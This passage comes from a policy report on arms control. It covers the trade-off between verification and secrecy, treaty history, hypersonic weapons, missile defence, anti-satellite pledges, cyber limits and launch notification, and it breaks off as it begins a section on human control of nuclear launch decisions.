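| Satellites detect 40% of violations without inspections | 50% | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The example leaves out that each side also learns the other's secrets. This only partly compensates for revealing its own, because if both sides discover how to find each other's missiles, both have more reason to shoot first in a crisis.

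AI could affect several rows at once. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that small satellites and AI improve monitoring but do not always make arms control easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of records from the data centres that train AI models. These records might show that a country had kept to an agreed limit, but combined with satellite images, hiring data and power consumption, they might also show how quickly it could mobilise its computers in an emergency. A rival can store the records and analyse them again years later with better software, so a cautious government has to assume the worst about what they could reveal.

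### Inspections in Iraq, Europe and the Soviet Union

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government. Coe and Vaynman instead looked at what officials in three periods believed about cheating, monitoring and the risks of inspection.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still obstructed international inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors there could also have learned how he protected himself. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his bodyguards. His fears were reasonable, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide. Coe and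 Vaynman conclude that the lack of adequate inspections contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. These treaties needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could easily spot them. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only inspections would have given enough assurance of compliance. Allied supervisors had already shown in defeated Germany that such inspections could work. But Britain would not accept them at home because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

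The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's silos without entering its territory.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate smaller, mobile missiles that satellites could not reliably track. Early in the talks, Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The final treaty allowed intrusive but more limited inspections. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength.

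These histories fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge how officials weighed the risks. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic opposition obstructs arms control only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. The 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban suggest that politics has more independent influence. Daley recalls that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The sides disagreed about other things too, but both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than technical calculations.

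### Civilian uses and military secrets

Daley also draws on a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, that helps explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly all military technologies are dual-use, meaning they also have some civilian use, so the theory distinguishes between them by how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

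If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, monitors need closer access to tell them apart. To judge the similarity, Vaynman and Volpe consider the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. If the technology is widely used, the same access reveals more about other weapons and industries. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about an army's tanks, but one at a drone factory may learn about many military and commercial products.

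They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives some of their main cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 and early satellites: agreements were easiest | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons and hypersonic vehicles: some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since about 1970: almost no agreements |

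Long-range missiles moved into the easiest category between the failed freeze of 1964 and SALT I. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, using the same boosters. The United States wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were mostly in hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch sites. This change may also help explain why SALT I succeeded, alongside better satellites. Both changes happened in the same years, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

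Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control as its uses multiplied. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what they were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and many spacecraft built for other purposes could double as weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The first had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the collapse in relations cannot fully explain the failures.

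Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. States nevertheless accepted international inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear technology, but did not expect them to learn much about the rest of the country's defences.

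The theory does not explain every outcome. States agreed to ban biological weapons even though biotechnology was in the category least favorable to agreement. However, the treaty has no system for checking compliance. Hypersonic vehicles have relatively few uses, which should make inspections tolerable, yet no agreement specifically limits them. Vaynman and Volpe count that case neither for nor against the theory because other factors made restraint unattractive.

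They expect AI to fall in the worst category. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and access to that code could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although other governments could then respond only after a violation had caused harm.

This prediction goes beyond their results, because their 24 cases were all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons, and they excluded technologies that merely improve other systems. Daley thinks that training the most advanced models is easier to monitor than the rest of AI, because it requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes the buildings hard to hide. But the same computers may also serve businesses and intelligence agencies, and he places them somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.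 A limit on large training runs therefore has better prospects than a general ban on military AI, which would require inspectors to examine ordinary software.

### Why states wait

States usually wait to restrict a weapon until at least one of them has it, even though acting earlier ought to be easier because nobody would have to give anything up. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised May 2026), Canfil attributes this delay to secrecy. The leading country hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

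A government that thinks it is ten years ahead in a new kind of weapon will see racing as better than an agreement that would give up its lead. If its rival is only two years behind, an early ban would have served the government better, but it may learn this only after both countries have built factories and trained troops. In Canfil's model, leading states can become trapped in competitions they cannot win, and early restrictions appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short.

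Canfil shows how rivals could miss a worthwhile agreement because they misjudge how likely an attempt to arm is to succeed and how much the weapon would be worth. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this problem. In their model, the monitoring state may fail to detect an attempt to arm, but both sides know its chance of success and the weapon's value.

Canfil supports the argument with data on early restrictions since 1850 and with two little-known cases, weapons that alter the weather and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. In the 1970s, states signed treaties against hostile weather modification and against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. Neither technology was as attractive to armed forces as AI is now, so these cases may be weak evidence of whether a government would give up a lead in AI. Daley's proposal for monitoring AI faces the same difficulty. He thinks Washington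 and Beijing might exchange warnings about large training runs if neither expected a lead to last, but a country that expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to join.

### Competing through arms control

Much of this work is about how to prove compliance safely. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) raises the earlier question of why adversaries would negotiate at all. The worked example assumed that a treaty saved each side 10. But a side that expects to win an arms race and gain an advantage worth 15 has no reason to give that up to save 10.

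Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state confident of superiority should prefer a treaty in which its rival concedes the advantage, because both would save the cost of an arms race. The argument is logical, but it requires the weaker side to accept in writing that it would lose, and leaders who disagree about who is ahead will not agree on those terms.

Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, argues that great powers have often used arms control to compete by protecting areas where they lead. She would rather restrain the most dangerous uses of new technologies than try to stop their development. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three aims of arms control, which are disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, so a competitive motive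 need not prevent an agreement that helps both sides.

Péczeli draws lessons from the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. Budgets had already forced the United States, Britain and Japan to restrain their shipbuilding, so the treaty partly recorded decisions they had already made. Competition then moved from battleships and aircraft carriers to smaller ships. Britain and the United States did not even build up to the limits because they hoped for further agreements, and this weakened their ability to deter Japan in the 1930s.

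On this reasoning, the easiest agreements today would cover what states have already decided not to do. When Péczeli wrote, the United States had no plans for nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles and had promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. A state gives up little by formalising such a decision, and doing so may discourage others from going further. But a rival that wants the weapon may see little reason to join.

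The powers also have different strengths. Russia and China have shown that they can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States struggles to maintain its own but leads in the advanced chips that AI needs. Péczeli expects Russia and China to show little interest in negotiating as long as they think they can outcompete the United States. She recommends offering talks while strengthening deterrence and production capacity. This could give the United States something to trade, but its rivals may see the build-up as a reason to build more themselves, and a government that has spent heavily to gain an advantage may find it hard to persuade its public to give it up.

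### Gray's objection

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the hostility that creates the need for arms control also prevents it from working, and that once relations improve enough for an agreement, nobody needs one. He called this the arms control paradox. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, quotes his conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant".

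The argument still has influential supporters. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies it to Russia and China. He writes that the United States needs no treaty with Britain or France, while Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States hopes to stabilise. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the criticism to a century of American experience.

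The first half of the paradox does not always hold. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain how hostile governments reached these agreements. Each side could detect atmospheric tests and count missile silos from a distance, so neither had to let enemy inspectors in. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect.

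Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that stability alone cannot explain these negotiations. The superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world affairs, which both feared could lead to war between them.

Trachtenberg objects that such agreements achieved little. American officials hoped that the ABM Treaty would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the largest Soviet build-up of counterforce weapons came after it. This is good evidence that the hope was mistaken, but it is weaker evidence against the treaty itself, which limited missile defences rather than counterforce weapons. The treaty kept down the share of surviving missiles that defences could intercept, while the share that a first strike could destroy kept rising. Nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if it had faced a nationwide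 American defence.

Payne also presents a narrower version of Gray's argument, that arms control cannot turn enemies into friends. The record supports this version much better. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, concluded that the political relationship affected the success or failure of arms control far more than arms control affected the relationship. Jervis's explanation of the progress under Gorbachev also supports this conclusion. But an agreement can be useful without improving relations, as Péczeli concludes from the naval treaties.

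Countries friendly enough to agree can still have reasons to fear each other, contrary to the second half of the paradox. In 1987, Washington and Moscow were on better terms than they had been a few years earlier, but each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former supporters of binding treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary cooperation would reduce nuclear dangers faster. The George W. Bush administration went further and considered formal arms control unnecessary and even dangerous. But relations can deteriorate again, and New START remained useful for years after they did. The United States and Russia signed it during a thaw in 2010, and it was still in operation after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia did not suspend its participation until 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

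In Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals can both gain from an agreement if each side can detect cheating in time and would rather avoid the cost of competing. This could hold even if Trachtenberg is right that Russia and China do not want stability as Washington defines it. Moscow and Beijing want limits on American missile defences, and Washington wants limits on their nuclear forces, so they have something to trade. It is much less certain that any of them would accept the limits the others want. Péczeli, who favours arms control, thought in 2024 that the conditions for it had been largely missing for fifteen years.

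## Choosing which weapons or conduct to restrict

Once negotiators think both sides could gain from an agreement, they have to decide what to restrict. They can ban a kind of weapon, cap its numbers, or limit where armed forces put it, how they test it and what they aim it at. They can also leave the weapon unrestricted and require only warning before a launch. What each rival gives up depends on the option, and some rules are much easier to obey than others.

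### Six kinds of restriction

Every restriction leaves something legal, and competition often moves there next.

| Restriction | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a class of weapon | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Research into vaccines and other defences |
| Cap numbers | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Any number of smaller warships |
| Restrict deployment | Seabed Treaty, 1971 | The same nuclear weapons on submarines |
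| Forbid tests | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground tests, and any number of weapons |
| Forbid targets | India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | Attacks on everything else |
| Require notice | US–Soviet agreement on missile launches, 1988 | Any launch, after a day's warning |

Bans and caps limit the weapons a country can have, so a government that wants to escape one has to build weapons first, which takes time and may attract attention. Rules about tests, targets and advance notice leave both sides' arsenals in place, so governments accept them more easily but can also break them immediately.

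### What made past limits hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. It counts attempts as successful only if they restrained what states did. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. Whether the limit works, they say, depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether rivals can see that they do, and how many countries have to agree.

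The ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. In 1995, states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had adopted them. Many armed forces could build such weapons, but none has fielded them. States gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because it still allows "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. It also defines the weapon by its purpose instead of its technical features, so improvements in lasers have not made it obsolete. An 1899 declaration against poison gas was less well drafted, because it covered only gas in projectiles. In 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that this was legal.

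The limits on submarine warfare were hard to obey. Maritime law required warships to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to look after the crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Early in the First World War, German submarines mostly followed the rules. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines, and Germany eventually began sinking ships without warning. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rules without solving this problem. Germany relaxed its compliance within weeks of the start of the Second World War, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

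Britain and Germany tried to avoid bombing each other's cities. In September 1939, both accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians, though Germany was already bombing Poland, which had little ability to retaliate. Both still allowed attacks on military targets, many of which were in or near cities, and their bombing was very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. Yet neither country used its large stocks of poison gas against the other. Schelling thought enemies could settle on a rule of "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" would have raised many questions about how much and where.

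Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually hold better than rules that permit some uses. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because states seldom accept a complete ban on a weapon they value. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899 and Britain did the same in 1921–22, but other powers refused both times. Even a simple rule may not survive if the weapon is useful enough. Two popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but European armies adopted them widely. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

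Complicated rules have sometimes worked, as in the American and Soviet nuclear treaties, but those treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status made almost no difference, while fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered a great deal. This record suggests that limits on what a few countries build or test in peacetime are more likely to work than rules about what they may attack in war.

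### Hypersonic missiles

The most modest way to limit hypersonic gliders is to count them in a wider nuclear treaty. New START covered gliders carried on intercontinental missiles, such as Russia's Avangard, but the United States and Russia disagreed about other designs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fitting Hypersonic Weapons into the Nuclear Arms Control Regime* reports that the United States did not regard its planned hypersonic missiles as a new type of strategic weapon under the treaty. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called this unacceptable. The dispute mattered little while neither country had a working missile of the disputed kind, but a new treaty would have to settle it.

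A ban on all hypersonic gliders would affect the United States differently from China and Russia. According to *Hypersonic weapons a challenge and opportunity for strategic arms control* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the United States had said that its gliders would carry only non-nuclear warheads, while China and Russia had made no such promise. A ban on only nuclear-armed gliders would therefore suit the United States well, but a ban on all gliders would take away a conventional weapon that the Pentagon wants for deterring China and Russia.

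Countries could also restrict where they put the missiles. In a set of briefing slides, Wilkening (2020) listed "keep-out zones" that would lengthen flight times. A glider at ten times the speed of sound covers about 175 kilometres a minute, so moving its launcher back from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres would give the target country almost six more minutes. Such a rule would work best for launchers on land, since ships and aircraft can return to the zone within hours. Wilkening also suggested keeping conventional gliders off missiles that used to carry nuclear warheads, and keeping nuclear and conventional forces at separate bases. These steps would make it easier for the target country to tell whether an incoming weapon is nuclear and whether it might hit nuclear forces.

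*Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024) recommends that governments brief each other on what their gliders are for, and that commanders with authority to launch them keep a hotline open. Wilkening questioned whether a hotline could prevent a misunderstanding. His doubt seems reasonable, because a commander who had just launched a surprise attack would also say the attack was limited.

Critics object that these proposals focus on the weapon rather than the danger it poses. *Technology acquisition and arms control thinking through the hypersonic weapons debate* (2022) argued that advocates had not established which change brought by hypersonic weapons was the most dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argued that a ban would constrain only expensive niche weapons that countries are unlikely to use in large numbers. Early experience in Ukraine supports part of this.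 In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Bugos (2023) quotes General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, who saw no "game-changing effects" from Russia's first hypersonic strikes there. But those strikes used a few conventional missiles, so they reveal little about how a government would react to gliders that might carry nuclear warheads.

If the main dangers are short warning times and uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, rules on bases and distances address them more directly than a cap on the number of missiles. A cap makes more sense in exchange for limits on missile defence.

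### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Russia and China want limits on American missile defences, and the United States would lose the most from such limits. How much depends on what Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, turns out to be. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower priority, "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea.

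The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems. A second stage, due by 2035, is supposed to add new technologies such as directed energy. The most controversial part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

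The programme could need thousands of these interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). They circle the Earth in low orbit, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. If one in 500 were within reach, a fleet of 5,000 could fire ten shots at a sudden launch.

Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years, about three times as much per year, for a system that would do everything Trump's order called for. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gap comes from a smaller design and how much from optimistic cost estimates.

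Congress may limit Golden Dome before any treaty does. The administration wanted much of the next year's money to come through reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. In November 2026, a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut the request in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success, as Lawrence reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). This warning indicates that the committee was not rejecting missile defence itself. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, maintained that work was continuing with money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

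One possible agreement would cap interceptors at a level that could stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian or Chinese one. But China has to plan to retaliate with whatever survives a first strike. Suppose the United States wanted a defence that could stop 50 North Korean warheads. China had around 600 warheads in 2025, but if an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, the same defence could stop 50 of the remaining 60. A cap low enough to reassure China would probably be too low for the United States, especially if North Korea kept building warheads.

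A ban on interceptors in orbit would be simpler. Nobody has deployed them, other countries would notice the launch of thousands, and the United States could keep its interceptors on land and at sea. The main objection is that orbital interceptors could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads, decoys or gliders, so a ban would remove what supporters of Golden Dome see as its most valuable layer. Moscow and Beijing may also offer few concessions in return, since Congress might never fund the programme.

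### Trading gliders for interceptors

Most arms control treaties trade limits on similar weapons, such as missiles for missiles. This does not work well when one country leads in defences and another in gliders. Williams (2019), in *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability*, proposed scenarios for limiting gliders through asymmetric arms control, in which the two sides need not accept the same limits.

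In a hypothetical case, one country builds interceptors and another builds gliders. The second country has 300 ordinary warheads, expects only 30 to survive a first strike, and wants 20 weapons to reach their targets in retaliation. A first strike would also destroy 90 per cent of its gliders, but interceptors could not stop the rest.

| Warheads the first country can intercept | Ordinary warheads that get through | Gliders the second country needs |
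|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 or more | 0 | 200 |

Without an agreement, the first country builds a defence that can stop 60 warheads, and the second responds with 200 gliders. The second country could instead build 500 more ordinary warheads, so gliders are cheaper unless each costs more than two and a half times as much as a warhead. Either way, 20 weapons still get through, so the first country gains nothing from its larger defence.

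Now suppose they agree that the first country will limit its defence to stopping 20 warheads and the second will stop at 100 gliders. Retaliation would still deliver 20 weapons. Both countries would save money. The first would face half as many gliders and could still stop a small attack by someone else. It would be worse off under the agreement only if its rival could not have afforded the extra gliders.

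This exchange could fail, however, because inspectors can count interceptors but cannot easily measure how well they work. If better software doubled the defence's capacity to 40 warheads, it would stop all the ordinary warheads and let through only 10 gliders, half the number the second country needs. A treaty would have to set the cap with some margin or provide for regular reviews.

Timing is also a problem, because Russia already has gliders in service while America's orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Russia would be exchanging real weapons for a promise not to build. The same interceptors could also be used against Chinese missiles, so if the United States accepted a low cap on them in a deal with Russia alone, China would benefit without giving anything up.

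The exchange also assumes that countries build gliders to get past defences. UNIDIR thinks this is only part of the motive, and that countries also want gliders because their rivals have them. In 2018, Putin presented Russia's new weapons as a way to overcome missile defence. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, thought Russia's existing warheads and countermeasures were already more than enough to do this. It suggested that the excess might be meant to persuade Washington that defence was futile, or might be "an elaborate jobs program". Limits on American interceptors might persuade Moscow to trade if its aim is to discourage missile defence, but would do little if its aim is to preserve jobs.

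### Anti-satellite tests and weapons in orbit

In April 2022, the United States promised not to destructively test anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and invited other countries to do the same. More than thirty governments have since made similar pledges. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by a large majority, though Russia and China voted against it.

The pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests sets a clear limit. Such tests are hard to hide and leave debris that threatens everyone's satellites. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and Russia's in 2021 produced about 1,500. A country that stops testing should also become less sure that its weapon works.

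The United States gives up relatively little by making the pledge. It destroyed one of its own satellites in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and it can still test interceptors against missiles. China, Russia and India have also destroyed satellites but have less experience with such interceptions, so they would lose more if testing ended. The main objection is that the pledge covers only one kind of test. It does not stop anyone from owning anti-satellite missiles, or from using jammers, lasers or spacecraft that attack at close range.

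Russia and China prefer a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. US administrations have objected that their draft would not restrict ground-launched missiles and provides no means of verification. It would also ban Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, so the United States would give up much more by accepting it now than when the two countries first proposed it in 2008. Russia's position is not entirely consistent. In 2024, the United States accused it of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

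In *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, Messmer (2026) hopes that talks on space will be easier than nuclear talks because governments are still forming their positions. This seems optimistic after almost two decades of argument over the same draft treaty. But she may be right that the powers could agree on safer behaviour. For example, they could promise to keep their spacecraft at least 500 kilometres from each other's early-warning satellites. A spacecraft approaching at 100 metres a second would then take more than 80 minutes to reach one, giving the satellite's owner time to ask questions.

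A promise never to attack satellites that warn of nuclear attack would be harder to keep in war, because China would have to spare an American satellite that was also helping to intercept its conventional missiles. Submarine crews faced a similar choice when the law required them to surface, which made them easier to attack. An enemy would give up less by keeping the promise if the United States put its nuclear warning sensors on separate satellites, but that would be expensive.

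### Cyber operations against nuclear command

In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the major powers agree not to break into each other's nuclear command and control systems. The rule would address a shared fear of having a rival's software in the systems that launch their weapons or prevent an unauthorised launch.

Bugos distinguishes three harms an intruder can do in a cyber operation: reading information, altering it, and preventing its owner from using it. A rule that forbade only the last two would let intelligence agencies keep spying. But the victim often cannot tell spying from sabotage, so a ban on all intrusion would be better than a ban on disruption alone, for much the same reason that "no gas" was a better rule than "some gas".

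Intelligence agencies would lose the most from the agreement because they value early signs that a rival is preparing its nuclear forces. Knowing that a rival is doing nothing unusual can also be calming. The United States would also lose a possible way to stop a North Korean launch, unless the agreement covered only its signatories.

The main objection is that nobody could check compliance. A government might discover an intrusion years later, or never, and the intruder might be a criminal or a third country. Fear of retaliation has supported many past limits, but it works poorly when the victim does not know that someone has broken the rule.

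The parties would also have to agree on which systems the rule protects. India and Pakistan faced a similar problem when they agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they solved it by exchanging lists of those facilities every January. Governments would not hand over a map of their nuclear command networks, but they could name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites and the communications systems that carry launch orders. However, many of these systems also serve conventional forces.

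A narrower measure already exists in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China could join a similar arrangement without revealing anything about its networks. Each government could also require its leader's approval for any cyber operation that might affect a rival's nuclear systems. Other governments could not verify this, but it would reduce the chance that a spy agency started a crisis its country's leaders had not considered.

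### Conventional forces in Europe

During the Cold War, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop an invasion. Limits on conventional forces could therefore make nuclear war less likely. The two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It set equal ceilings on each alliance's conventional forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and lower ceilings for any single country.

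| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for one country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The negotiators chose to limit the equipment that an army needs for a large surprise attack. Extra limits in particular zones made it harder to mass forces near a border. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, and former Warsaw Pact states made most of the cuts.

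The treaty soon became outdated, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO. In 1999, the parties signed an adapted version with national ceilings, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, which Scharre and Lamberth think was probably a response to American plans for missile defence sites in eastern Europe. Russia stopped taking part altogether in 2015 and completed its withdrawal in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

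Even if the treaty had survived, its ceilings would probably not have prevented the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had roughly 3,000 tanks in active service in early 2022, about half its old national ceiling. The limits were designed to balance two alliances, so they gave little protection to Ukraine, a smaller country outside both.

Numerical ceilings suited tanks, which are large, expensive and slow to replace, but small drones are cheap and quick to replace. Ukraine built more than a million of them in 2024, many from civilian parts. If a country's factories could make 100,000 a month, it could produce a permitted stock of 20,000 in six days. Inspectors who counted every drone in its depots might still know little about how many it would have in a war. Ukraine would also lose the most from a ceiling, because drones help it hold off a larger army.

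A ceiling might work for large armed drones that need runways and ground stations. It would have to define them by range and payload, and designers would soon build drones just below those thresholds.

Long-range strike missiles are easier to limit than small drones because countries make fewer of them and some need distinctive launchers. A treaty could cap launchers above a certain range, or keep them out of agreed zones, as Wilkening suggested for hypersonic weapons. But a launcher can fire again after reloading, and some missiles fit inside ordinary shipping containers. Under such a treaty, Russia would lose part of its ability to strike deep into Europe, and European countries would have to restrain missile programmes they began because of Russia. They are unlikely to do so while the war in Ukraine continues, or soon after it ends if they expect another attack.

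### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice is the least demanding option, because each side keeps all its weapons. Under their 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and give the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give these notifications. Russia and China have a similar agreement. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, although they have had no formal dialogue on further measures since 2012.

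In May 2026, Messmer proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) devote one of their regular meetings to a launch-notification agreement that covers all of them. She thinks such an agreement "ought to be achievable" because three of the five already have two-way agreements and China voluntarily told the United States and some Pacific countries about a missile test in 2024.

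Of the ten pairs among China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France, seven already have commitments on advance notice of ballistic missile launches. The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding commitment from 2002, covers six of these pairs because every country except China belongs to it. China's agreement with Russia covers the seventh. China still lacks standing arrangements with the United States, Britain and France.

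China would give up some secrecy, because a rival that knows when and where a missile will fly can position ships and aircraft to observe it. It has already accepted this risk with Russia, but it trusts Russia more.

The main objection to requiring advance notice of missile tests is that it does not limit weapons or tests and that an attacker could disguise a first strike as a test, although a single announced test would be poor cover for a strike on hundreds of targets. In practice, notice helps only if it reaches the people who watch the radar. In January 1995, Norway told Russia and other countries that it was about to launch a scientific rocket, but the message never got to the Russian radar operators, and the launch set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin.

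Existing agreements also leave out some of the weapons that now cause most concern. *Hypersonic weapons non proliferation and arms control* (2023) notes that the Hague Code may need changes to cover hypersonic missiles fully, because it was written for ballistic ones. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and the 2005 agreement between the two countries does not cover cruise missiles. A new agreement could avoid this gap by requiring states to give notice before testing any missile above a certain range, however it flies. Accidents can't be announced in advance, so the five powers would also need a reliable way to call each other within minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, is developing a prototype hotline for all five, but the powers have discussed the idea since 2019 without adopting it.

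## Keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control

Hotlines and launch notifications are designed for people who judge warnings of an attack and decide how to respond. Nuclear powers are now adding AI to the systems that support those decisions. Several have promised that a person will always decide whether to launch, a rule that draws less open disagreement than most proposed rules for military AI. But a leader who makes the final decision could still depend on software for almost everything he or she knows about the attack.

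### AI in the chain of decisions

A launch order comes near the end of a chain of six steps, and AI could enter at any of them.

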